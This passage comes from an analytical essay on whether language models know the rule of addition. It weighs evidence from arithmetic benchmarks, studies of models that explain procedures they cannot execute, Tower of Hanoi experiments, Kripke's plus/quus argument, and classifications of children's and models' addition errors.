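The puppet studies show that children who count unreliably can still know something of the principles. The later studies show that children can also count fluently while knowing surprisingly little of them. We can't infer from either result which is true of a language model, because its training is nothing like a childhood. But the disagreement led to better tests. A child who rejects every unusual count will catch most of the puppet's errors, so a high score in the original task could come from familiarity with the normal routine. A test of whether a model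 can spot mistakes in long addition should therefore include correct working in an unusual layout.

### Whether any failure can be excused

The main objection to the slip view is that it could explain away any failure. Someone could use the same reasoning to claim that a cat knows long division but fails to carry it out. If we count correct sums as evidence that a model knows the rule but dismiss all its errors as slips, no record of sums could count against the claim that it can add.

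Firestone answers that we can test an excuse by removing the supposed obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they can't make the sounds. So in the 1970s, researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. The excuse had been reasonable, and its failure strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

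Firestone gives a similar example involving machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all did little or no better than chance. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes were touching. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Poor eyesight or a restricted choice of answers couldn't explain the difference. Firestone accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability, but he thinks far fewer explanations are left to try.

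Anyone who blames a model's errors on slips has to test each excuse by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the model improves, without supplying the ability in question. A calculator would fix almost any model's sums without showing that the model can add, and enough extra training might teach the rule instead of showing that the model already knew it. Lampinen's few examples are unlikely to have taught the models English grammar, so they probably helped reveal an ability the models already had. GPT-3 also did better on four-digit sums after seeing a handful of solved ones, and it is unlikely to have learned to carry from so few. But it still got three out of four wrong, and a lack of examples can't explain those errors.

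In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies neatly to language models. When people fail, psychologists can often point to something temporary, such as tiredness or distraction, and see what happens when it passes. A badly chosen prompt or scoring method is not quite comparable. He thinks a closer match would be a network in which several mechanisms compete to control the output. He also warns against a double standard, in which researchers ignore people's mistakes but expect a network to be almost perfect before crediting it with competence.

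For addition, the most obvious factor to remove is the lack of room to write out the steps. Yan and colleagues had already done this to some extent by telling the models to think step by step, and the models still made mistakes. Those errors must have had another cause, perhaps slips within the written steps. That is plausible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got about one sum in 500 wrong. But Llama 3 8B got two out of three wrong, and anyone who thinks it knew the rule would have to find what caused it to fail on most sums and show that its accuracy recovers when that cause is removed.

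## The view that models can explain addition without being able to do it

According to the third view, explaining addition and doing it are separate abilities in a language model. A person who can explain carrying has usually done a lot of it, but a model may have learned the explanation from textbooks and the calculation from worked sums, without connecting the two.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

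In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model replied that 9.11 is larger, "since 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models correctly explained that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used the same two numbers as its example and this time concluded that 9.90 is larger. Zhang calls this pattern "computational split-brain syndrome".

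Claude got much of the procedure right even though its answer was wrong. It correctly compared 90 hundredths with 11 hundredths, then drew the opposite conclusion. Its answer of 0.21 is what column subtraction gives if you borrow for the tenths column and forget to take 1 from the ones. A supporter of the slip view could therefore cite this example too, and a few conversations can't show how often the models make the mistake.

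Other models get both the answer and the explanation wrong on this kind of question. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B working out whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model reasons that 11 is greater than 8, so .11 must be greater than .8, and its answer follows from that reasoning. Children make the same mistake when they read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number.

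*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes errors in comparing decimals to tokenization. Software often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares 11 with 9. This can't fully explain the error, because Qwen models read one digit at a time. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that the error in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the format of the prompt, such as whether "Q:" comes before the question. A model whose answer changes with such a detail can probably compare decimals, but not reliably.

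### Three claims about the cause

Zhang traces the split to how language models represent numbers, how they compute, and how they learn.

The claim about representation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers a model starts with for each token. An embedding has to serve every context in which its token appears, including dates, prices and software versions, and Zhang argues that the resulting average never becomes a clean mathematical quantity. Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". But nothing in the first prompt suggests arithmetic, and many people would also think of the date.

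Zhang also found that the embeddings are not in numerical order. For example, 10 is closer to 1 (a distance of 0.20) than to 9 (0.55). Zhang says that 6 is closer to 10 than to 7, but the distances given show the opposite (0.59 to 10 and 0.40 to 7). In any case, symbols don't have to resemble the quantities they stand for. We can add with a printed 8 even though it looks more like a 3 than a 7.

Zhang's most ambitious claim is about computation. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which gathers information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms it. Zhang argues that for 43 × 78, attention can only blend what is already there, so the feed-forward part has to produce 3354. That part can only approximate multiplication because it is built from straight-line pieces, so training fills it with memorised pairs of problems and answers.

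To support this, Zhang tracked Llama 2's internal state through ten additions and ten multiplications. Its similarity to the final state rose gradually across the layers, from about 0.07 to about 0.48. This pattern could come from a model assembling an answer from stored patterns or from one carrying out an exact method over many layers.

The third claim is that training separates instruction from execution. A model learns to predict both the text of a lesson on multiplication and the text "23 × 17 = 391", but nothing forces it to use the lesson when it produces the answer. Zhang took 250 problems, 50 for each of five operations, and wrote each as an instruction, an equation and a sentence stating the result. Zhang then used a method called t-SNE to plot Llama 2's internal representations in two dimensions, and the instructions, equations and sentences formed separate clusters.

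A t-SNE map tries to keep close neighbours together, but the distances between its clusters can mislead, and Zhang acknowledges that it may miss relevant structure. Direct measurements also put the instructions further from the equations and sentences than those were from each other, so the separation doesn't depend on the map alone. The bigger problem is that the instructions are a different sort of text. A recipe and a restaurant bill for the same soup would probably be far apart too. To show that a model explains and calculates with separate mechanisms, researchers would have to disable one ability and see whether the other remained. More direct evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its calculation comes from a Claude model that described ordinary carrying after adding 36 and 59 by another method.

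### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that measured how often models can define a concept but not use it. The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them all out. They call such a set a keystone. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still lack the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

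The researchers used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, but none from arithmetic. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fit the concept, write its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

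The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misjudged just over a quarter of the examples they were asked to judge. The published failure rate for judging is 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means no better than guessing between two options. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said they didn't rhyme.

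Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example, and later to judge what they had written. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier answer about a third of the time, while this happened only about 2% of the time with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed on 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so the two models seem to have different problems.

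These results are good evidence that a correct definition is a poor guide to what a model can do. It is harder to tell how much models differ from people, because the researchers answer the objection that the tasks were simply hard with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with human scores. Many people could define a Shakespearean sonnet and then write a bad one. Addition is a clearer case in one respect, because a correct description of the procedure specifies every step, whereas a definition of a sonnet doesn't include instructions for writing one.

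### Following a supplied procedure

If a model fails because it hasn't worked out the procedure, supplying the procedure should help. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

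Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models handled small stacks well but began to fail at 7 or 8 disks and soon scored close to zero. When the prompt included the complete solution procedure, the models failed at about the same point. The same thing happened with a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers. Yan and colleagues got a similar result when they supplied the rule for long addition.

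The checkers result is weaker than it looks because the procedure in that prompt tells the model to try moves and back out of dead ends, so following it still involves a search. The Hanoi procedure does determine every move, but it calls itself repeatedly, so the model has to keep track of many unfinished steps. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used a simpler rule that tells the model which disk to move at each step, and accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. They attribute this to small errors that build up, not to a failure of reasoning.

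Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the Apple researchers had mistaken limits on output for limits on reasoning. A model needs about ten tokens for each Hanoi move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks, and some models had written that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. A third puzzle, about crossing a river, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it.

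The objection about the river was correct, and the revised version of the Apple study leaves out the impossible cases. The objection about length explains much less. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before 9 disks, well within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 10 disks, the first mistake usually came within about 100 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the puzzle in short stages, each with a short answer, and the model still had trouble at around 8 disks. But it reliably solved a river crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

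A later experiment broke the task up much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. For each move, they made a fresh request containing the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, and collected more until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

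In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step was wrong both times. Nearly all its errors were therefore slips, although one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. The model could clearly carry out the steps of a stated procedure and work out the new position after each move. But each request covered only one move, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed the winning position on to the next request, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have managed the whole sequence alone. It suggests the difficulty lies in getting through a long calculation without a slip. A model may likewise add almost any column correctly and still get a forty-digit sum wrong.

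### What a correct program shows

Lawsen also asked four models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this with what he describes as very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens each, though he ran only a few trials. In his view, the models understood the procedure and had failed only at writing out its results.

A program is a stricter test than an explanation in English. A reader can fill in a vague instruction such as "carry if necessary", but a working program has to specify exactly when to carry and what to do with the leftmost carry, and it has to handle numbers of any length. If a model writes a correct addition program that doesn't use a built-in adder, it can state the addition rule completely.

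But it could have copied the program. Shojaee and colleagues point out that solutions to their puzzles are probably in the models' training text, and programs for column addition surely are too. A program for an unfamiliar machine is better evidence, because the model has to express the method in new terms. *ISA-Bench* (2026) uses unusual sets of machine instructions. When models failed its tasks, they often had a plausible strategy but couldn't turn it into working code. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged the strategies.

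Even a model that writes an original program may not be able to follow it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for models to solve 40 kinds of algorithmic task: reasoning in ordinary language, writing a program and working through it themselves, and writing a program for a computer to run. Running the program on a computer beat ordinary reasoning by 31.6 percentage points. When the models worked through the program themselves, the gain was only 0.15 points. They often wrote a program that gave the right answer when a computer ran it, but not when they worked through it themselves.

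This is better evidence than the t-SNE map or the 9.11 example for a gap between stating a procedure and executing it, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are unconnected. A person who writes a correct program will also make mistakes when tracing it by hand through several hundred steps.

### Cannot, or was not trained to

Zhang goes further and argues that reliable execution is impossible for this type of network, whatever its size or training data. If that were true, we could predict errors in addition from the network's design without testing any sums.

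The argument doesn't work for addition. Straight-line pieces can't multiply every pair of real numbers exactly, but a column of digits has only 200 possible cases, and a network built from such pieces can match any finite set of cases. The network's output can also be inexact as long as the right digit gets the highest score, because the software then picks a whole token and discards the small inaccuracies. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that this rounding at every step is why models can be perfect on short tasks.

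Zhang also appeals to complexity theory, wrongly claiming that multiplication lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using gates that count their inputs. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that multiplication is in TC<sup>0</sup>, and addition is easier still.

Small networks have also learned to add almost perfectly or even exactly, including the NanoGPT model that wrote its answers backwards. Zhang discusses research on models trained only on arithmetic and replies that these models avoid the problem of averaged embeddings because they never see 9.11 used as a date. But if the same type of network can add after one kind of training and not after another, the obstacle comes from the training, and the network's design does not rule out addition.

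The claim is weaker still when a model can write out its steps. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that, given unlimited precision and room for intermediate steps, some setting of a network's parameters would solve every problem of this kind. Zhang accepts that written steps extend what a network can compute but treats them as a workaround and leaves them out of the main analysis. That is reasonable for a theory of direct answers, but it doesn't show that a model can't add at all, just as testing people without paper wouldn't show that they can't do long division.

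None of this guarantees that training will find the right parameters. Training to predict text rewards a model for reproducing both lessons and sums, and the model can get quite good at both without using one to improve the other. That part of Zhang's third claim is plausible, and it leads us to expect a gap between explaining addition and doing it, whose size depends on the model, the task and the training. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out its working, it got almost every sum right in the tests by Yan and colleagues. Its few errors don't show that it cannot add, since accountants make errors too.

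### Explanation without use

Suppose a model explained addition perfectly but got most sums wrong. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), people have long taken fluent explanation as a sign of understanding. Whether they should in this case depends partly on what else the model can do with its explanation.

There is a good case that such a model understands addition. We think a mathematician who is bad at mental arithmetic still understands it. Understanding why ten ones make a ten is conceptual knowledge, and a model could show it by finding the mistake in someone else's working or by explaining why a method fails. A model that writes a program to add numbers is also using the rule, even if a computer does the adding.

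The case against this view is that we trust people's explanations because of how people come to have them. A pupil who can explain carrying in her own words has nearly always carried many times, so her explanation is evidence of the skill. A language model has read far more explanations of carrying than any pupil, and could reproduce one without having the skill. Mancoridis and colleagues make this point about definitions, and Ryle made an earlier version of it with a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the moves. The mathematician and the surgeon differ from the model because they could once do what they explain, or can still do it slowly.

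Both sides could agree that reciting the rule for carrying is not enough to show understanding. If a model describes carrying but can't determine whether 7 + 5 produces a carry, it is only reciting. But if it can apply the rule to any single column and can find and correct a missed carry, it would be odd to deny that it understands the rule, even if it loses its place in a forty-digit sum. Most of the models in this debate are closer to the second case, although we could not have learned this from their explanations alone.

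## Whether a record of answers can show which rule is being followed

All three views rely on records of a model's answers. Any record is finite, but the addition rule covers infinitely many sums. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke used addition as his main example to argue that no list of past answers could settle which rule a person had been following. He took the argument from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

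### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, Jones says 125. A sceptic then suggests that, given what Jones has always meant by "plus", the answer should have been 5. Perhaps Jones meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer to every sum Jones has ever done, so the record fits both equally well. More sums would not show which rule Jones follows, because any record contains a largest number, and the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from plus only above that number.

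Kripke agreed that the suggestion was wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and Kripke wanted to know what that fact is. Jones might say that adding means counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic can then ask whether Jones meant counting by "count", or something that matches counting only for small heaps.

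The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, and that Jones calculates well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes between an answer being correct arithmetically and being correct given what the speaker means by "plus". If a language model answers 392 to 147 + 255, a researcher can mark it wrong without knowing anything about the model. But calling the answer a slip also implies that the model was following the addition rule and departed from it.

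### What Jones would have said

The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, on this view, Jones meant plus all along because Jones would have answered 125 if asked. The reply seems to suit language models well. After training, a model's parameters fix the scores it gives every possible next token, so it has a definite disposition even for sums nobody has given it.

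Kripke first objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before reading them. We can therefore define another function that agrees with plus for all the numbers Jones could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Everything Jones would ever say fits this function as well as it fits plus.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained GPT-2 small to add. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, they consider the reply that training gives a model something like a disposition, which extends to new cases. They answer that the sceptic can ask whether it is a plus disposition or a quus disposition. Training might give a model accurate probabilities for sums like those it has seen, but nothing in those sums guarantees that longer ones will follow the same pattern. A model also has a limit on how much text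 it can take in.

### Someone who forgets to carry

Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly fails to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Asked for 147 + 255, Smith would say 392.

If what Smith means depends only on what Smith is disposed to answer, then Smith means the function that fits those answers. This function adds each column, writes the last digit of the total and never carries. Under it, 392 and all of Smith's other answers are correct. We would like to call 392 a mistake, but we can do so only if we already assume that Smith means plus, which is what the dispositions were supposed to show.

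Defenders of dispositions have a partial reply. *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* argues that, for many ordinary words, nobody could be disposed to make systematic mistakes. If someone always called chairs "tables", we would conclude that they meant something else by the word. We might say the same of Smith if he never carried and saw nothing wrong when a teacher pointed to the missing 1. Most people who forget to carry would correct the answer after looking at their working, which suggests that they were trying to add. The sceptic can still object that people sometimes "correct" an answer that was right.

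Anyone who calls a model's wrong sum a slip faces the same problem. Repeating the sum helps a little. If a model answers 402 nine times and 392 once, no single function fits all ten answers, because a function gives one result for each pair of numbers. We can reasonably treat 402 as the normal result of the model's method and 392 as a departure from it. This doesn't assume that the method is addition, and the repeated answers of 402 rule out a fixed habit of never carrying. But a model that followed some version of quus could produce the same ten answers.

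The problem is worse when a model's usual answer is wrong. Llama 3 8B got about two-thirds of the sums wrong in the tests by Yan and colleagues. If we inferred its rule from its most common answer to each sum, we probably wouldn't conclude that the rule was addition. To show that the model has the rule for addition but makes mistakes most of the time, we would need evidence other than its final answers.

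### Better conditions

A defender of the dispositional reply could ask what Jones would say under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a much larger memory. Kripke thought nobody could know. A person whose brain had been stuffed with extra matter might go insane, or start answering like someone who means quus. We could add the condition that Jones successfully carries out the intention to add, but then we would be assuming what we set out to prove. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, shows that the conditions must rule out infinitely many other possible meanings without mentioning what Jones means. For example, if Jones meant subtraction by "plus", the answer to 68 + 57 would be 11, and if he meant multiplication it would be 3,876.

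The philosopher Simon Blackburn defended the idea by pointing out that even a glass has dispositions it could never show. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add some numbers. We don't conclude that Jones has the makings of a world chess champion just because Jones could beat Magnus Carlsen with a brain like that.

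Jared Warren has proposed a more modest version, which requires only that Jones is clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted, and that the proportion of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as Jones does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who gives the sum every time might still mean some function other than addition and be calculating that function wrongly.

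The slip view also depends on ideal conditions. Researchers can do more with a model than with Jones, such as giving it more room to write out its working or starting it a thousand times from the same state. But they should choose the conditions beforehand. If they keep changing the prompt until the model gives the right sums and then call those conditions ideal, they have used the addition rule to choose the conditions that are supposed to show that the model has that rule.

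### Simpler rules

Quus seems an absurd thing to mean, partly because it is so contrived. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a teacher of a course on philosophy and AI, gives another example of a contrived rule. A child asked to continue 1, 3, 5, 7 could answer 111 and explain that these are the solutions of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0. The child's rule fits the first four numbers, but almost everyone would expect 9.

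The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that this preference is more than a habit of ours. On his view, someone who "quadds" has to start doing something different when the numbers get big, whereas someone who adds does not. Jones has no intention to make such a change, so Jones means plus. This argument requires some rules to be objectively more natural than others. In science, naturalness explains why some properties figure in laws, but Boghossian doubts that this kind of naturalness extends to mathematical functions. Kripke had already objected that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what Jones means, but does not establish what fact would make either of them true.

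This last objection is less serious for someone testing a model, whose job is to choose between hypotheses. But the rule people find natural may not be the one a network tends to learn. Researchers call a learner's tendency to extend its examples in one way rather than another its "inductive bias". Barman and colleagues gave a model extra labels showing which digits belonged in the same column, and it managed longer sums, though its accuracy still fell. They attribute most of the improvement to the bias the labels introduced, since the labels contained no instructions for carrying.

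A function that matches addition only up to a certain length is also a much more plausible explanation of a network's answers than of Jones's. Even with marked columns, GPT-2 small went from almost always right to almost always wrong within four digits of the longest numbers it had trained on.

### Being corrected by others

Kripke's own answer was to ask when other people are entitled to say that Jones means plus, instead of looking for a fact about Jones alone. He thought they are entitled to say so when Jones agrees with them often enough, especially on simple sums, and when any wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, but Smith's 392 is the kind of answer people give when they forget to carry, so others can correct Smith without concluding that he means something else. Someone who had always lived alone would have nobody to disagree with,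 so whatever seemed right to them would count as right.

Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem as Jones. Together, its members have done only a finite number of sums, and the answers they agree on fit countless functions besides addition. Whatever seems right to the community would also count as right.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the community answer to language models. It argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. By that standard, neither a pocket calculator nor a language model that never made a mistake would be following the rule. This may be a sound view of what it takes to mean something, but it makes wrong sums irrelevant, and we can't use it to predict whether a model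 that adds ten-digit numbers correctly will also add forty-digit ones correctly.

Kripke's own criterion seems easier for models to meet, since it requires agreement and recognisable mistakes, and many models show both. Barman and colleagues still see a difference, because an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model in a test faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. But a pupil in an exam faces a fixed list too, and a model is also corrected outside tests, by developers who reward right answers during training and by users who point out wrong ones. Barman and colleagues make a more useful point when they remark that a community's practice settles which answers count as correct but doesn't explain what ability produces them.

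### Success on unfamiliar sums

Researchers often try to overcome the limits of a record of answers by testing models on "out-of-distribution" problems, which are unlike those in the training data. If a model trained on numbers of up to six digits can add eight-digit numbers, it has presumably learned something general.

Barman and colleagues reply that this only makes the record longer. In their version of Kripke's argument, the training data replace Jones's past sums. A good score on seven- and eight-digit numbers rules out a function that goes wrong at seven digits, but not one that goes wrong at nine. They add that some tests described as out-of-distribution stay close to the training data, so a high score may only show that a model can handle small changes.

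Barman and colleagues also consider a more optimistic idea from learning theory, in which a learner assumes that a general claim is true and gives it up at the first counterexample. If the claim is true, the learner is right from the start, and if it is false, the learner will eventually find out and change its mind once. Barman and colleagues object that this works only if the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the learner meets more cases, which is what Kripke's sceptic disputes. A more practical difficulty for a researcher testing addition is that one wrong sum refutes the claim that a model always adds correctly, but not the claim that the model has the rule and sometimes makes mistakes.

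Barman and colleagues are right that no finite test can prove that a model has the addition rule, even if the test includes unfamiliar problems. But they also conclude that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use, and they describe the collapse of accuracy on longer numbers as what the plus and quus problem predicts. Kripke's argument gives no reason to expect that collapse, because it applies just as well to a model that has got every sum right at every length anyone has tried.

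This argument also applies to people. Every child learns to add from a limited number of examples, and every teacher marks a limited number of answers. If that made it impossible to learn the rule, nobody would know how to add. The argument can't show by itself that models differ from us. To show that, Barman and colleagues need their experiments, in which accuracy dropped steeply just beyond the lengths used in training. They argue that if a system had learned the rule, its accuracy should decline more gradually, as limits of memory and precision cause more errors. We can check this only by working out how fast slips should accumulate in longer sums.

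In everyday life, we accept evidence that would never satisfy Kripke's sceptic. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that we rely on children and computer chips after testing them. The essay describes a test in which OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass, and no teacher would set the longer ones. We trust the short exam because we know roughly how children learn multiplication and where they go wrong. We know much less about how a model might go wrong, so we can conclude less from its results on the same exam.

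### Choosing between named rules

A test can exclude particular rules even if it can't exclude every possible one. Suppose we suspect that a model never carries, or that it decides whether to carry by looking only at the two digits in the next column to the right, ignoring any carry into that column. The table shows the answers each method would give.

| Sum | Addition rule | Never carrying | Looking one column to the right |
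|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 456 | 579 | 579 | 579 |
| 128 + 255 | 383 | 373 | 383 |
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 392 | 302 |

We could learn a good deal about which method a model uses from a few sums like the third, repeated to allow for slips, but nothing from even a thousand like the first. Long random sums are also good tests of some rival rules. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so a system that never carried would get about 17% of sums right when each number had three random digits, and about six in a million when each had twenty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 99.81% on sums of up to 20 digits is overwhelming evidence that it does not follow that rule.

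There will always be rival rules that differ from addition only on untested sums. We have no reason to take most of them seriously, including quus, but some are worth testing because they are suggested by features of the model, such as the length of the longest numbers in its training data or the way its software splits digits into tokens.

We can't tell from the answers alone which of the remaining rivals to expect, so it makes sense to look at how the model produces its answers. Researchers can start with its written working, but according to the essay this is more output from the model and may not show how it reached its answer. They can also examine the network itself. If it treats every column in the same way and passes the carry along, they have a reason to expect correct answers at lengths they have not tried. Separate tricks for different lengths would give them a reason to expect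 failures, and some idea of where to look. Lewis said that nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do something different when the numbers get big. Researchers can check whether anything inside a network changes as the numbers grow.

Even then, Kripke's sceptic would not be satisfied. Kripke considered the suggestion that a machine might embody the addition function, and replied that real machines are finite and break down. He thought that whether an output counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended the machine to do. Designers build pocket calculators to add, so we know what would count as a fault. Nobody wrote an addition procedure into a language model, so there is no design to check its steps against, and researchers have to work out from the network itself what procedure, if any, it has learned.

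## What the wrong answers look like, and how errors grow with length

A wrong answer is often better evidence about someone's method than a right one. Almost any way of adding gives 50 for 41 + 9, but very few give 1,345 for 328 + 917 (the correct sum is 1,245). In the 1970s, researchers who wanted to build computer tutors used wrong answers like this one to work out how schoolchildren were calculating.

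### Faulty procedures in children

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil who gave both of those answers and also wrote 989 + 52 = 1,141 and 66 + 887 = 1,053. The pupil knew how to carry but never cleared the old carry. In 328 + 917, the 1 carried from the ones column belongs only in the tens, but the pupil also added it to the hundreds and got 13 instead of 12. A child who tracks carries on their fingers could make this mistake by forgetting to fold the fingers down again.

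Whenever a column came to 10 or more, another pupil wrote down the carry and dropped the other digit. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his mistakes were random. He once correctly set up a word problem as 2,975 + 1,828 but answered 3,191. From right to left, his columns came to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

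In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call an error systematic if some procedure produces it. Anyone who thinks a pupil is using a particular faulty procedure should be able to predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and which digits the pupil will write. A slip is an unintended mistake. In several thousand subtraction tests, Brown and VanLehn found that nearly all systematic errors came from small variations on the correct method. They thought many of these variations began when a pupil who had missed or forgotten a step got stuck, for example when borrowing from a zero, and improvised.

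Children's errors are harder to diagnose when they improvise, because they may improvise differently next time. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that some faulty procedures were replaced by others within a short time. Orey and Burton (1992) point out in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half the children they analysed. An error that disappears at the second attempt may therefore be a slip, or it may come from a missing step that the pupil fills in a new way each time.

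If a language model has only learned patterns, its errors should cluster on sums the patterns don't cover, such as those with particular lengths or arrangements of digits. If it has learned the rule but sometimes slips, its errors should be scattered across the columns, become more common in longer sums because there are more columns, and mostly disappear when the model tries again. The view that explaining and calculating are separate abilities is compatible with either kind of error, but it predicts that stating the rule, or reading it in the prompt, won't help much.

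### Misaligned digits and missed carries

Bie and colleagues at Google collected errors from six models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer", where A and B were random numbers of equal length. Each model did 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in all. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a reply if any number in it was the correct sum. They tried other prompts, but none did significantly better.

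Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum and mostly avoided this decline.

Most of the errors were of two kinds. In one kind, misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, and shifting the second instead gives 555,555 + 1,234,560 = 1,790,115. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random number would pass that test only about once in 50,000 tries.

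The other kind involves a close carry, a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. The model carries a 1 when the total is 9, or fails to carry when it is 10, so the next digit to the left is wrong by one. For example, a model that answers 302 to 147 + 255 has left out the carry to the hundreds from the tens column, which comes to 10. Bie and colleagues looked only at the first wrong digit from the left. If models wrote random wrong digits, only about 2% of errors would fit this description.

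Together, the two kinds made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For the other three models, the share was between 55.6% and 77.5%. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

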